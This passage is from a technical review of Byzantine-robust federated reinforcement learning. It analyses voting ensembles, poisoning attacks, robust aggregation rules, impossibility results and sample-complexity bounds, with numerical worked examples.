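Using more groups lets the vote withstand more corrupted agents, but leaves each group with less data. Guaranteeing the result against f corrupted agents takes at least 2f + 1 groups, even if the vote would otherwise be unanimous, so the average group has at most N/(2f + 1) agents. This is slightly less than 1/(2α), however large the federation is. Groups must therefore average fewer than five agents if 10% of agents are corrupted, but can average nearly 50 if only 1% are.

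The experiments could hardly reveal this drawback because the ensemble reached the maximum reward on both CartPole (500) and Inverted Pendulum (1,000). A task on which 30 agents learn a visibly better policy than six would be a more informative test.

### Why the vote held with nine corrupted agents

Under the Normalized attack on CartPole, voting raised FedPG-BR's reward from 101.4 to 500. Under the random-action attack on Inverted Pendulum, combining several policies raised the trimmed mean's reward from 152.7 to 1,000. On CartPole, the robust rules with three, five or seven groups matched the plain average's reward without attack. However, nine of the 30 agents were corrupted, and the certificate for five groups covers at most two corrupted agents. Covering all nine would take 19 groups of one or two agents each, which would leave very little federated training.

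The robust rules inside the groups must therefore have provided much of the protection. If the agents are randomly divided into groups of six, each group has only a 9% chance of containing no corrupted agent. A plain average needs a group with no corrupted agents, and Fang and colleagues found that it remained vulnerable even with the vote. The median can often tolerate one or two corrupted agents out of six. In more than 99% of random divisions, at least three of the five groups contain no more than two corrupted agents, so their policies can outvote the others.

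This explanation is less convincing when more agents are corrupted. If 12 of the 30 agents are corrupted, three or more groups are at least half corrupted in about a third of random divisions. Fang and colleagues report that voting still worked with 40% of agents corrupted. But agent IDs determine the groups, so this result may reflect a favourable division. Repeating the test with many different divisions would show whether it does.

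Their test with differing agents, mentioned earlier, is also weak evidence that the ensemble works for agents that need different actions. They made the environments differ by adding zero-mean random noise to the rewards. If each reward gets fresh noise, the agents still have the same expected rewards and therefore the same best policy.

### An attack that the vote did not stop

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) tests the ensemble under less favourable conditions, with ten of 30 agents corrupted and two placed in each of five groups, so that no group is clean. The corrupted agents do not know the server's rule or see other agents' updates, and they keep their own updates within the usual range. The attack targets the small share of decisions in each run about which the policy is least certain.

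The table shows how much the attack reduced reward on average, relative to training without it. A successful landing in LunarLander earns at least 200. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm must swing its tip above a line, rewards range from −500 to 0.

| Rule | LunarLander, one policy | LunarLander, vote | Acrobot, one policy | Acrobot, vote | CartPole, one policy | CartPole, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
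| Plain average | −57 | 80 | 351 | 121 | 2 | 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 | 114 | 111 |
| Median | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 | 43 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 | 6 | 66 |

Voting reduced the loss in seven of the 12 comparisons and increased it in five. The median was the only rule that did better with voting on all three tasks. The certificate does not cover five corrupted groups, so these results are consistent with it, but they show that the ensemble's success beyond its guarantee depended on the attack.

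When the groups voted, the plain average lost less than any robust rule on every task, although in Fang and colleagues' tests it was the only rule that the ensemble could not protect. Very large false updates ruin an average, but the false updates in the voting test stayed within the usual range. The same thing happened with the seven cleaning robots when the false reports were plausible.

The trimmed mean was also at a disadvantage because the server dropped fewer values from each end than there were corrupted agents. It dropped one from each end within each group, where two agents were corrupted, and five from each end when all 30 agents trained one policy, where ten were corrupted.

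Each figure is a mean over only three versions of the task, and the results varied widely. With FedPG-BR and the vote on CartPole, the attack lowered reward by 139.5, 0 and 192.4. The −57 for the plain average means policies trained under attack earned more reward than those trained without it.

This variation also weakens the evidence for Zheng and Chen's main claim, that the timing of an attack matters separately from its content. In their first test, on LunarLander with FedPG-BR, tampering at every decision caused a loss of 37. Tampering at about 6% of decisions caused a loss of 92 when they chose the decisions at random and 148 when they chose the least certain ones. In a later test with three versions of the task, the mean loss was 116 with random timing and 219 with chosen timing. In one version, however, random timing caused the larger loss, 198 compared with 148. This appears to be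 the version from the first test, where random timing caused a loss of only 92. If so, the losses from two runs of nearly the same attack differed by 106, while random and chosen timing differed by only 56 in the first test.

### Looking for a pattern over several rounds

An attacker that stays within the usual range may still push in the same direction every round. On LunarLander, Zheng and Chen tested two defences that check for this pattern. A direction auditor compares each update with that round's coordinate-wise median, and an accumulator also adds up the evidence against an agent over time. Before the tests, they required the median and largest losses over three versions of the task to both be below 49.7, and training without an attack to reach at least 90% of its usual reward.

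| Defence | Median loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 371 |
| Direction auditor | 90 | 154 |
| Accumulator | 38 | 82 |

Both defences reduced the damage but failed the test. The auditor gave corrupted agents an average score of 0.586 and honest ones 0.215, yet it rejected only about a third of the corrupted updates in each round. The accumulator caught about 98% of them, but it also rejected 23% to 32% of honest updates, which wastes the work of about five or six of the 20 honest agents. Without an attack, training with the accumulator reached only 88.6% of the usual reward.

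Zheng and Chen suggest also monitoring agents' behaviour, such as which states they visit and how the policy changes in states they visit repeatedly. This might detect an attack that updates alone do not reveal. But the server would need information from the trajectories, which federated agents normally do not share, and a corrupted agent could falsify that information too.

### Correct calculations from a false environment

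An agent can do harm even if it follows the protocol correctly. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who alters what a few agents observe, such as their rewards. These agents then learn from the altered observations as usual and send their results to the server. The attacker does not know the environment's transition probabilities or see the honest agents' data.

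The attacker also has a limited budget, which caps the distance between the true and altered observations. Suppose an attacker changes the reward one of ten robots receives for cleaning from 4 to −4. At θ = 0, that robot's true gradient changes from 1 to −1, so the average falls from 1 to 0.8. Training slows but still goes in the right direction. To cancel the nine honest gradients, the false reward would have to be −36. If rewards are known never to exceed 4 in size, the server can limit such an attack without access to the rewards themselves, because no single run within that bound can produce an update larger than 2 at this policy.

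Ma and colleagues tested their attack on six tasks, from CartPole to simulated walking and running. They found that a few corrupted agents could poison the whole federation, not just slow its training, and that the attack did more damage than the simpler ones they compared it with. A follow-up paper, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024), included robust training methods in the comparison and again reported consistent damage.

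Fang and colleagues exclude such attacks as impractical, while Ma and colleagues consider them easy to carry out. The latter give the example of someone who buys a networked device that takes part in a federation and feeds false signals to its sensors. The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. An attacker who controls the agent's software can send false updates directly, but one who can reach only the sensors has to falsify the agent's environment.

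The distinction does not affect an aggregation rule with a worst-case guarantee, because the guarantee already allows corrupted agents to send anything. But it matters for defences that verify an agent's software or calculations, because the robot with the false reward would pass every such check. It calculates the correct gradient for the rewards it observes.

### Testing the policies that agents send

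Ma and colleagues also propose a defence that gives each agent's policy credit according to its performance. How well this works depends on where the policies are tested. The robot that loses 4 whenever it cleans learns to wait, which is the best policy in its altered environment. If each agent tests its policy in its own environment, this robot can truthfully report a good result and earn full credit.

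The server could expose the mistake by testing the policies in an environment that the attacker cannot alter. However, the server must have such an environment, as in FedPG-BR, and the tests take many extra runs. Testing 30 policies ten times each takes 300 runs per round. The server's environment must also resemble the agents' own. If an honest robot waits because cleaning really does damage its building, its policy would score as badly in the server's test as the corrupted robot's.

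Language models are easier to check when the task is to answer questions, because the server can ask the same questions itself. An agent trained with a method like FGRPO could send its answers along with its update. The server could mark them, so an agent would gain no extra weight by falsely claiming a perfect score. The server could also calculate how likely the current model was to produce each answer, and investigate the very unlikely ones.

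These checks have limits. Marking only the final result would miss false or harmful text earlier in an answer, even when the result is right. A corrupted agent could also submit genuine answers with an update that it did not calculate from them. Honest agents would have to reveal questions and answers that they may have joined a federation to keep private.

If agents send only parameters, the server can apply each update to a copy of the model and test the copy on its own questions, much as *FLTrust* uses a small dataset held by the server. If the model answers half of the questions correctly, a test of 400 questions measures its accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Such a test would catch an update that wrecks the model but could easily miss one that lowers accuracy by one point, and these small losses can add up over many rounds. Reusing the same questions would make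 comparisons between rounds more precise, but it would not detect damage to abilities that those questions do not test.

### Where to place checks when there is no server

In a network without a central server, some agents have to check updates. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), a paper on decentralised federated learning in general, considers which ones to choose. It favours agents with many connections, agents that lie on many of the shortest paths between others, and sets of agents that together have as many neighbours as possible. Ideally, every agent either checks updates itself or is directly connected to one that does.

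The number of checkers this takes depends heavily on the network. If 29 agents are each connected only to one central agent, that agent is the only checker needed. If 30 agents form a ring, each checker covers itself and its two neighbours, so the network needs ten checkers, one at every third position. All agents in a ring have the same number of connections, so only coverage matters when choosing checkers.

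Even with coverage, a false update can do harm before it is checked. In the ring, two ordinary agents sit between each pair of checkers. If one of them is corrupted, it can send a false update directly to the other. The next agent along is a checker, but the check works only if that agent recognises the update as false and is not corrupted itself.

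## Can a server tell an unusual agent from a corrupted one?

Robust rules limit the influence of reports that lie far from the others, whereas FedDIA, the weighting rule for navigation robots, can give extra weight to a robot in an unusually hard building. Robust rules are designed for federations with corrupted agents and FedDIA for honest ones, so neither resolves how a server should treat an unusual report that could come from an honest or a corrupted agent.

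### Ten reports with two explanations

Suppose ten robots each report how much more reward action A earns than action B in their own environment. Two report −5, six report 0 and two report 5. The server is told that two robots are corrupted, but not which two.

If the −5s are false, the honest mean is (6 × 0 + 2 × 5)/8 = 1.25, and A is the better shared choice. If the 5s are false, the honest mean is −1.25, and B is better. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them. Tossing a coin to choose between 1.25 and −1.25 doesn't help, because the error is then 0 or 2.5, which averages 1.25.

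A trimmed mean drops the two lowest and the two highest reports and returns 0. No rule has a smaller worst-case error, but the result does not reflect the rare environment, because the rule drops both pairs, including the honest one.

More data would not change this. When all agents share one environment, their honest reports converge as they collect more samples, and the error that corrupted agents can force shrinks in proportion to α/√T. Here the honest reports are already exact and still differ. If f robots report −D, f report D and the rest report 0, the unavoidable error is

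$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,D,$$

which does not depend on T. Nor do more robots help if the proportions stay the same. With 200 robots reporting −5, 600 reporting 0 and 200 reporting 5, the error is still 1.25.

### When agents evaluate a policy together

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks*, prove a similar result for agents without a server. The agents share an environment and all see its state, but each receives its own rewards. They exchange estimates and try to agree on the value of a given policy, measured by the honest agents' average reward. No algorithm can guarantee the right answer if even one agent may be corrupted.

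In the proof, agent i receives a reward of i at every step. With ten agents, the honest agents' average reward is 6 if agent 1 is corrupted and 5 if agent 10 is. For γ = 0.9, the policy's value is therefore 60 or 50. In both cases, the corrupted agent follows the algorithm using its original reward. Agents 2 to 9 receive the same messages either way, so they must reach the same answer.

The corrupted agent in this proof may invent its reward, but if it does so consistently, its messages look just like those of an honest agent in an unusual environment. The argument also applies to a federation with a server, since the server would receive the same messages in both cases.

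Hairi and colleagues then relax the goal from the equal average to any weighted average of the honest agents' rewards, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than h − f of the h honest agents. With eight honest agents and f = 2, the limit is six.

The example of the ten robots shows why. Every weighted average of the honest reports lies between 0 and 5 if the −5s are false, and between −5 and 0 if the 5s are false. Only 0 lies in both ranges, and an average of 0 gives no weight to the two honest robots that reported something else. The trimmed mean, which is 0, therefore meets the relaxed goal perfectly while ignoring the rare environment.

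Hairi and colleagues also propose an algorithm, BDTD, in which each agent computes a trimmed mean of the estimates it receives and then takes a temporal-difference step using its own reward. They prove only that the honest agents' estimates approach one another. The value these agents agree on may keep changing, and the theorem doesn't bound its distance from any weighted average. The proof covers only the case of one feature, while the experiments used 40.

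In those experiments, ten agents, two of them corrupted, evaluated a random policy in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. BDTD did best overall against three attacks. With Krum, the agents still agreed closely, but their estimates were poor, so agreement alone does little to guarantee accuracy.

### An error that more data does not remove

An earlier method, Byrd-TD, has a bound on the error itself. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, also combine a trimmed mean with temporal-difference steps. They measure the differences between agents by δ², a limit on the average squared distance between an honest agent's reward and the honest mean. Over time, the squared error falls towards a floor proportional to

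$$\Big(\frac{N-f}{k}-1\Big)\,\delta^2,$$

where k is the smallest number of values that any honest agent averages after trimming. If every agent hears from every other and trims f values from each end, k is N − 2f and the factor in front of δ² becomes f/(N − 2f).

For the ten robots, this factor is 1/3. The variance of the eight honest reports is 4.69, and a third of that is 1.56, or 1.25². The floor in Wu and colleagues' bound therefore depends on f, N and the differences between honest agents in the same way as the unavoidable error in the example, apart from additional constants.

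Sparse networks do worse. With 100 agents, 10 of them corrupted, the factor is 0.125 if all agents communicate with each other. If each honest agent receives messages from only ten others, one of them corrupted, the factor is 9, or 72 times as large.

The floor also depends on how far back an agent applies each temporal-difference error. It can correct only the current state's value, or also the values of states it visited earlier. Correcting states further back improves the approximation when all agents are honest, but it can raise the floor by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ)², or 100 for γ = 0.9. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend applying errors only a short way back when rewards differ widely.

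Hairi and colleagues describe Wu and colleagues' analysis of the trimmed mean as implicitly assuming identical rewards. This is inaccurate because δ² appears in the bound, and the error floor vanishes only if δ² is zero or no agent has to trim anything. The two results are consistent, since exact evaluation is impossible when rewards differ and Wu and colleagues bound the trimmed mean's error.

### Bucketing and learned weights

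The same limit applies in supervised learning. If each agent's loss is ½(θ − x)², where x is its report, its gradient is θ − x. For the ten robots, the average honest gradient is then θ − 1.25 or θ + 1.25. Whatever θ the server chooses, the square of this average is at least 1.56 in one of the two cases. That is a third of G², the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the average honest gradient. The general limit described earlier, of order αG², also scales with G².

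This limit also applies to reinforcement learning, because estimating a mean reward is a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one action. Applying the remedies from supervised learning takes more care.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, designed attacks that exploit differences between honest agents to get past existing defences. Their remedy, bucketing, works much like median of means, but it uses small random groups and allows any robust rule in place of the median. As with the 1,000 cleaning robots, averaging within groups first can stop the rule from removing the influence of an honest minority, such as the agents in a rare environment.

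But a server cannot use bucketing to tell which of two minorities is honest. The ten robots' reports are symmetric around 0, so the median of random buckets is still 0 on average.

Bucketing also increases the proportion of corrupted inputs. If the ten robots form five buckets of two, the two corrupted robots land in different buckets eight times out of nine, and 40% of the averages are then corrupted, compared with 20% of the original reports. Allouah and colleagues also object that bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the differences between honest robots. An unlucky division can put the two 5s together and the two −5s together, so the averages still range from −5 to 5. In their tests, nearest-neighbour mixing estimated the honest mean more accurately than bucketing throughout training.

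Another remedy lets the server learn the weights. In FedLAW, by Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, the server chooses the model θ and the agents' weights wᵢ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,L_i(\theta).$$

Here Lᵢ is agent i's loss. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be positive. In each round, agents first send gradients, which the server uses to compute a trial model. They then send their losses and gradients for that trial model, and the server shifts weight towards agents whose losses are low and whose gradients point the same way as the combined update.

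For the ten robots with eight equal weights, this objective has two equally good solutions. One keeps the zeros and the 5s, the other keeps the zeros and the −5s, and the error is either 0 or 2.5. Raising the cap to 1/6 makes the best solution use only the six zeros, which again excludes the rare environment. Low loss is evidence that an agent agrees with the others, but an honest agent in a rare environment may disagree with them.

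Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW consistently beat other robust methods in image classification, including a test on handwritten digits with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, and very uneven data. Their theorem explains little of this success. It bounds the error of the combined gradient by a sum of terms for differences in loss, differences in gradient, variation between clients and sampling noise. It guarantees a roughly correct direction only when the average gradient is longer than this bound. Larger batches reduce only the sampling noise. If H is the typical distance between an honest client's expected gradient and the honest mean, the terms in H alone add up to about 32H when 80 of 200 clients are malicious.

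Using FedLAW for reinforcement learning would raise further problems. Agents would need fresh trajectories to evaluate the trial policy, so each round would require more samples. If expected reward replaced loss, the weights would tend to favour agents in easy environments. In the navigation tests, weighting by reward was the worst of the four rules when no robot was corrupted. A corrupted agent could also claim a good result that the server cannot check.

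### Differences that do not conflict

Honest agents can differ greatly without giving the server conflicting evidence. Suppose ten agents are locating a beacon, and some measure only how far east it is while the others measure only how far north. The two groups' reports differ, but all the honest ones are consistent with a single location. The server can reject a false report if enough honest agents measured the same coordinate.

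*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states that an algorithm can find an exact solution despite f corrupted agents if and only if a general condition called 2f-redundancy holds. This condition, which *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits to Gupta and Vaidya, requires every group of at least N − 2f honest agents to have the same best solutions as all the honest agents together. It is also necessary without a server, as *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) explains.

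With ten agents and f = 2, any six honest agents must be enough to locate the beacon. At least three honest agents must therefore measure each coordinate, so that at least one measurement remains when any two of the eight honest agents are left out. If only two measured north, the two corrupted agents could claim to have measured it too, but report a different value, and the server would have two reports for each value.

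The ten robots with conflicting rewards fail the condition because the six zeros have a mean of 0, but four zeros and two honest 5s have a mean of 1.67. Ignoring sampling noise, the condition always holds if all agents draw data from the same distribution. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that it can also hold when their data differ, provided that N − 2f honest agents have enough information to solve the problem.

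Real measurements contain noise, so different groups rarely have exactly the same best solution. An approximate version of the condition allows the solutions to differ slightly, and the survey describes it as necessary and sufficient for a deterministic algorithm to come correspondingly close to the right answer. More data can therefore reduce differences caused by noise, but not those caused by a real conflict between environments.

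### Agents that each know part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, agents that explore different parts of one environment are like the agents that measure different coordinates. Maity and Mitra extend Robust Async-Fed-Q to this setting. They call the agents that can visit a state–action pair its source agents, and the server updates that pair's Q-table entry using only their reports.

They require the share of corrupted agents among the sources of every pair to be at most α, with α below 1/2. A majority across the whole federation would not be enough, for the reason given in the first section. Let N_src be the number of source agents for the pair that has the fewest, and let Λ be the lowest rate at which any source agent visits one of its pairs. Leaving out logarithms, the error is at most of order

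$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{src}}\,\Lambda\,T}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\Lambda\,T}}\right).$$

This is the full-coverage bound with the size of the smallest source group in place of the size of the whole federation. If the federation has 500 agents but only 100 can reach each pair, the noise term is √5 (about 2.2) times as large as it would be if all 500 could. Both terms still shrink to zero as T grows, and no agent has to see the whole environment.

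The experiments used a grid with 100 states and 50 actions, where a fifth of the agents covered each state-action pair. With 2% of agents corrupted and sending −1,000,000, the error fell as agents collected more samples per round and as the federation grew from 250 to 2,000 agents, which raised the number of sources per pair from 50 to 400. In separate tests, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N_src and 1/√Λ, as the theorem predicts.

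These tests are strong evidence that the method can combine partial knowledge, but weak evidence that it can tell unusual agents from corrupted ones. All honest sources for a pair were estimating the same number, and the false reports were very far from it. As in some of the full-coverage tests, the trimmed share must also have differed from the one given by the theory's formula.

The theorem also assumes that the server knows which agents are genuine sources. Suppose eight honest agents can reach a remote area and ten corrupted agents cannot. If the server relies on agents to report where they have been, all ten corrupted agents can claim to have visited the area and outnumber the honest sources. To check these claims, the server would need evidence of where each agent has been, which the agents' value estimates do not provide.

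### Sharing only what the agents agree on

When environments do conflict, agents can share the part of the model they agree on and keep the rest private. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, analyse this approach for supervised learning. They argue that with one common model, a server cannot distinguish honest differences from attacks, so some error remains even with unlimited data. In their method, as in PFedTD-Rep, agents share features and keep their weights private, but the server combines the feature updates with a robust rule instead of a plain average.

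This removes the conflict in the ten-robot example. If the only shared feature is the constant 1, each honest robot fits its own weight of −5, 0 or 5 and predicts exactly. The honest robots' updates to the feature are therefore all zero, so a false update stands out. The robot in a rare environment keeps its own answer, and a corrupted robot's private weight affects no other robot.

Toso and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient for the shared features has no permanent term from honest differences. What remains are terms that fall with the number of rounds and a term that falls with the number of samples per agent. The theorem assumes that

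- one set of features, with suitable private weights, fits every honest agent's data up to noise;
- each agent fits its private weights exactly, and uses separate samples for the feature update;
- the honest agents are varied enough to identify the features; and
- the corrupted share is small enough for the robust rule.

Several of its conditions also apply only near the true features. If no common features fit all the agents, their updates conflict again and the permanent error can return.

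Using a robust rule in PFedTD-Rep is an obvious next step for reinforcement learning, but the proof would have to change because a temporal-difference update depends on the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, not on a fixed label. The approach also leaves open the original question of which single policy is best for all honest agents, because it lets each agent learn its own.

### A guarantee for groups of similar agents

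*Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) gives a finite-sample guarantee that holds when environments differ and some agents are corrupted. The setting is linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and costs are quadratic. A drone or robot arm near its target position often behaves approximately like this.

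The server keeps one model of the dynamics for each group of similar agents. Each agent finds the model that best predicts its own data and sends a gradient for improving it. The server uses a resilient averaging rule to combine the gradients within each group. Each agent then computes a controller from its group's model, uses the controller to collect more data, and repeats the process with twice as much data.

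For an agent in a group with m honest members, the expected extra cost over T steps, compared with the best controller, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{m}}+\lambda\sqrt{dT}+(p+h)\,T.$$

Here d depends on the numbers of state and action variables, and λ is the constant of the resilient rule. For a good rule, λ is about the ratio of corrupted to honest agents in the group. The misclassification term p falls exponentially as agents collect more data, and h measures how much the dynamics differ within a group.

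Because of the hT term, the bound on average regret per step never falls below the order of h, so the guarantee is useful over a long run only if the agents within each group are nearly alike. The server must also know how many groups there are, the groups must be far enough apart to distinguish, and corrupted agents must be a minority in each. Fallah and colleagues list an earlier distributed method by Dong and colleagues that also handles both differing and corrupted agents, and its bound has a similar term that does not vanish over time.

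Grouping would help the ten robots if the corrupted ones, which falsely report −5, formed a group of their own. They would then mislead nobody, and the honest robots that reported 5 could keep that answer. But the corrupted robots could claim to belong with the robots that reported 5. That group would then have two honest and two corrupted members, so no rule could reliably recover its answer. Fallah and colleagues leave agents that misreport their group to future work. They suggest assigning groups at random at the start, to stop corrupted agents from gathering in one group, and using clustering methods that filter out suspicious members.

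Comparing reports can protect a rare environment from this attack only if the environment has more than f honest agents, because all f corrupted agents can claim to share it.

No published guarantee appears to cover Q-learning or policy gradient methods in general Markov decision processes when transitions differ between agents and some agents are corrupted. Wu and colleagues allow different rewards but only evaluate a fixed policy in one environment. The control result depends on linear dynamics.

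### Information from outside the reports

Engineers may know in advance how much environments can differ, such as the range of winds in which their drones fly. If honest reports can differ by at most D, the trimmed mean of a single number is off by at most fD/(N − f), or 0.25D for the ten robots. When D is small, identifying the corrupted agents is less important because even those that go undetected do little harm. But if the engineers set the limit too low and the server rejects everything beyond it, it will discard the honest agents it could have learned most from.

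Trusted data can settle some cases that a limit cannot. In *FLTrust*, the server computes an update from its own data, discards any client's update that points in the opposite direction, and weights the rest by how closely their directions match its own. If the server had data from an environment where A earns 5 more than B, it would reject the −5s and keep the 5s.

To find out whether the robots reporting −5 are lying, the server would have to test the actions where those robots work or obtain trustworthy evidence of the conditions there. Data from the common environment would not help, because the difference there is 0 whichever pair is honest. Even data from an environment where the difference is 5 would show only that such environments exist, and the robots reporting −5 could still be telling the truth about theirs.

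## When joining a federation still saves samples under attack

When all honest agents share one environment, the server can limit the harm from corrupted agents without identifying them, but the agents still need extra samples because of that harm. Maity and Mitra frame the problem as whether more data helps or hurts. A federation under attack may lose its linear speedup, and it may even need more samples per agent than an agent that learns alone. The second outcome usually requires far more corrupted agents than the first.

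### The published bounds

The table shows roughly how many samples each agent needs to reach an error of ε, which is the sum of the clean term and the corruption term. Both terms omit constants, logarithms and shared factors such as powers of the effective horizon. Where a paper bounds the error by 1/√(NT) + α/√T, setting this bound equal to ε and solving for T gives about (1/N + α²)/ε². All six methods assume that the agents share one environment.

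| Method | Setting | What ε measures | Clean term | Corruption term | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | Policy gradient | Squared length of the gradient | 1/(N^(2/3) ε^(5/3)) | α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3) | Strict limit on the noise in every trajectory; bounded variance of importance weights; server collects data |
| ByzPG | Policy gradient | Squared length of the gradient | 1/(N ε^(3/2)) | √α/(√N ε^(3/2)) | Bounded average noise; server collects data |
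| Res-NHARPG with minimum-diameter averaging | Policy gradient | Lost reward, beyond what the policy formula cannot represent | 1/(N ε²) | α²/ε² | Fisher information bounded away from zero |
| Byzan-UCBVI | Value tables, exploring in episodes | Average reward lost per episode while learning | 1/(N ε²) | α²/ε² | N ≥ 3f + 1; agents follow the server's policy |
| Robust Fed-Q | Q-table, with a simulator | Largest error in the table | 1/(N ε²) | α/ε² | α below 1/16; many agents |
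| Robust Async-Fed-Q | Q-table, from the agents' own experience | Largest error in the table | 1/(λ_min N ε²) | α²/(λ_min ε²) | α below 1/16; many agents; every agent visits every pair |

ε measures different things in different rows, so ranking the methods by their powers of ε makes no sense. A policy can have a tiny squared gradient and still earn almost no reward, as the cleaning robot's did after the bad round. We can instead compare how many corrupted agents it takes for the corruption term to exceed the clean term, and how many samples each method saves over a lone agent under the same measure.

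### Where the √N limit comes from

For Res-NHARPG, Byzan-UCBVI and Robust Async-Fed-Q, the two terms are equal when α² = 1/N, or f = √N corrupted agents. FedPG-BR has the same limit, since its terms are equal when α^(4/3) = 1/N^(2/3). With 100 agents, the limit is 10 corrupted agents. For the median of means in Robust Fed-Q, the terms are equal when α = 1/N, so one corrupted agent is enough to reach the limit, as it is for ByzPG.

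Averaging partly cancels honest agents' errors, but corrupted agents can all push the average in the same direction. If one honest report has a typical error of 1, the average of N reports has a typical error of 1/√N. A corrupted agent that keeps its report within the honest range can shift the average by about 1/N, so f of them can shift it by about f/N, which is as large as the average's typical error when f = √N.

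The next table gives each agent's requirement in a federation of 100, as a share of what it would need alone.

| Method | Limit on f | None corrupted | 1 corrupted | 10 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | √N | 4.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| ByzPG | 1 | 1% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Res-NHARPG with minimum-diameter averaging, Byzan-UCBVI, Robust Async-Fed-Q | √N | 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| Robust Fed-Q | 1 | 1% | 2% | 11% |

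A method with a higher limit is not always better. FedPG-BR's limit is ten times ByzPG's, but with ten corrupted agents FedPG-BR saves fewer samples. Its limit is higher because its clean term is larger and takes more corruption to exceed.

The number of corrupted agents a federation can tolerate grows more slowly than its size N. A federation of 10,000 could tolerate 100, which is only 1% of its members. If the corrupted share α stays fixed, adding agents eventually stops helping, because a sample requirement of 1/N + α² never falls below α². With 10% corrupted, a federation reduces the samples needed by at most a factor of about 100, and 100 agents are enough to reach half that factor. With 1% corrupted, the maximum factor is 10,000. For Robust Fed-Q, the maximum is only 10 with 10% corrupted and 100 with 1% corrupted.

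Suppose an operator has 100 trusted agents and could admit 900 strangers. Without the strangers, each trusted agent needs 1% of the samples it would need alone. If 5% of the strangers are corrupted, admitting them all reduces this to 0.3%. If 20% are corrupted, admitting them all raises it to 3.3%, so the operator would do better to turn them away. The two options are equally good when about 95 of the 900 strangers are corrupted. This calculation uses the α² rule and ignores constants.

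Maity and Mitra's tests allow a rough check of the limit. With 32 of 3,200 agents corrupted, the corruption term in the error should be a little over half the noise term, apart from constants, because √N is about 57. Corruption raised the error from 0.19 to 0.25 on cliff walking, from 0.11 to 0.18 on the frozen lake and from 0.153 to 0.173 in blackjack. These increases of 13% to 64% are about the size expected from the theory. The taxi results are less useful because the reported errors are inconsistent. For 1,600 agents, one part of the paper gives an error of 0.30 with corruption, while another gives 0.51 without it.

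### When learning alone would be better

If we ignore constants, every method in the table beats learning alone for any α it allows. Constants change this. Let c be the factor by which they enlarge the corruption term, so that the federation's error is 1/√N + cα times that of a lone agent with the same amount of data. The corruption term overtakes the noise when

$$f>\frac{\sqrt N}{c},$$

but the federation's guarantee becomes worse than the lone agent's only when

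$$f>\frac{N-\sqrt N}{c}.$$

The second number is √N − 1 times the first. With 100 agents and c = 10, the federation loses its linear speedup after one corrupted agent and its whole advantage after nine.

Chen and colleagues state the constants for Weighted-Clique, the rule inside Byzan-UCBVI, so we can compare its guarantee with a lone agent's. Suppose 100 agents with equal amounts of data estimate one number, and the server wants 95% confidence. In units of the typical error of one agent's average, a lone agent can guarantee an error of at most 2.7. The federation can guarantee 0.54 when no agent is corrupted, and each corrupted agent adds about 0.33. With two or more corrupted agents, corruption therefore accounts for most of the federation's error bound, and with seven or more, the lone agent has the better guarantee.

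FedPG-BR's constants are larger. With 100 agents and 1,000 trajectories each, its bound is worse than the same theorem's bound for a single agent once five or more agents are corrupted.

These figures are guarantees, and actual performance can be much better. For Fan and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, with three of ten agents corrupted, the noise and corruption terms add up to nearly 50 times a lone agent's noise term, but FedPG-BR still clearly outperformed a single agent. The theorem has to cover the worst possible attack, which the tests probably did not include.

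Few other studies compare a federation under attack with a lone agent. Ganesh and colleagues compare Res-NHARPG with undefended federations of the same size, and Maity and Mitra compare larger federations with smaller ones. These tests can show that a defence works, but without a lone agent as a baseline, they can't show that an agent gains by joining.

Robust Async-Fed-Q also does not cover the limit of 10 corrupted agents in 100, because its trimmed share must stay below one half. In the earlier problem with ten states and five actions, a federation of N agents with √N corrupted first meets this condition at about 1,600 agents, 40 of them corrupted.

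### Neural policies

The √N limit for Res-NHARPG holds with minimum-diameter averaging, which is too slow for large federations. With the much faster trimmed mean, the corruption term in Ganesh and colleagues' bound includes the factor Δ², the smaller of the number of parameters d and 4(N − f). The requirement, as a share of a lone agent's, is then

$$\frac1N+\frac{f^2\Delta^2}{N^2}.$$

With 100 agents, ten of them corrupted, and a large neural network, Δ² = 4 × 90 = 360. The clean term is 0.01 and the corruption term is 0.01 × 360 = 3.6. (The exact λ gives the slightly larger 4.4 mentioned earlier.) Under the bound, each agent therefore needs 3.6 times as many samples as it would alone.

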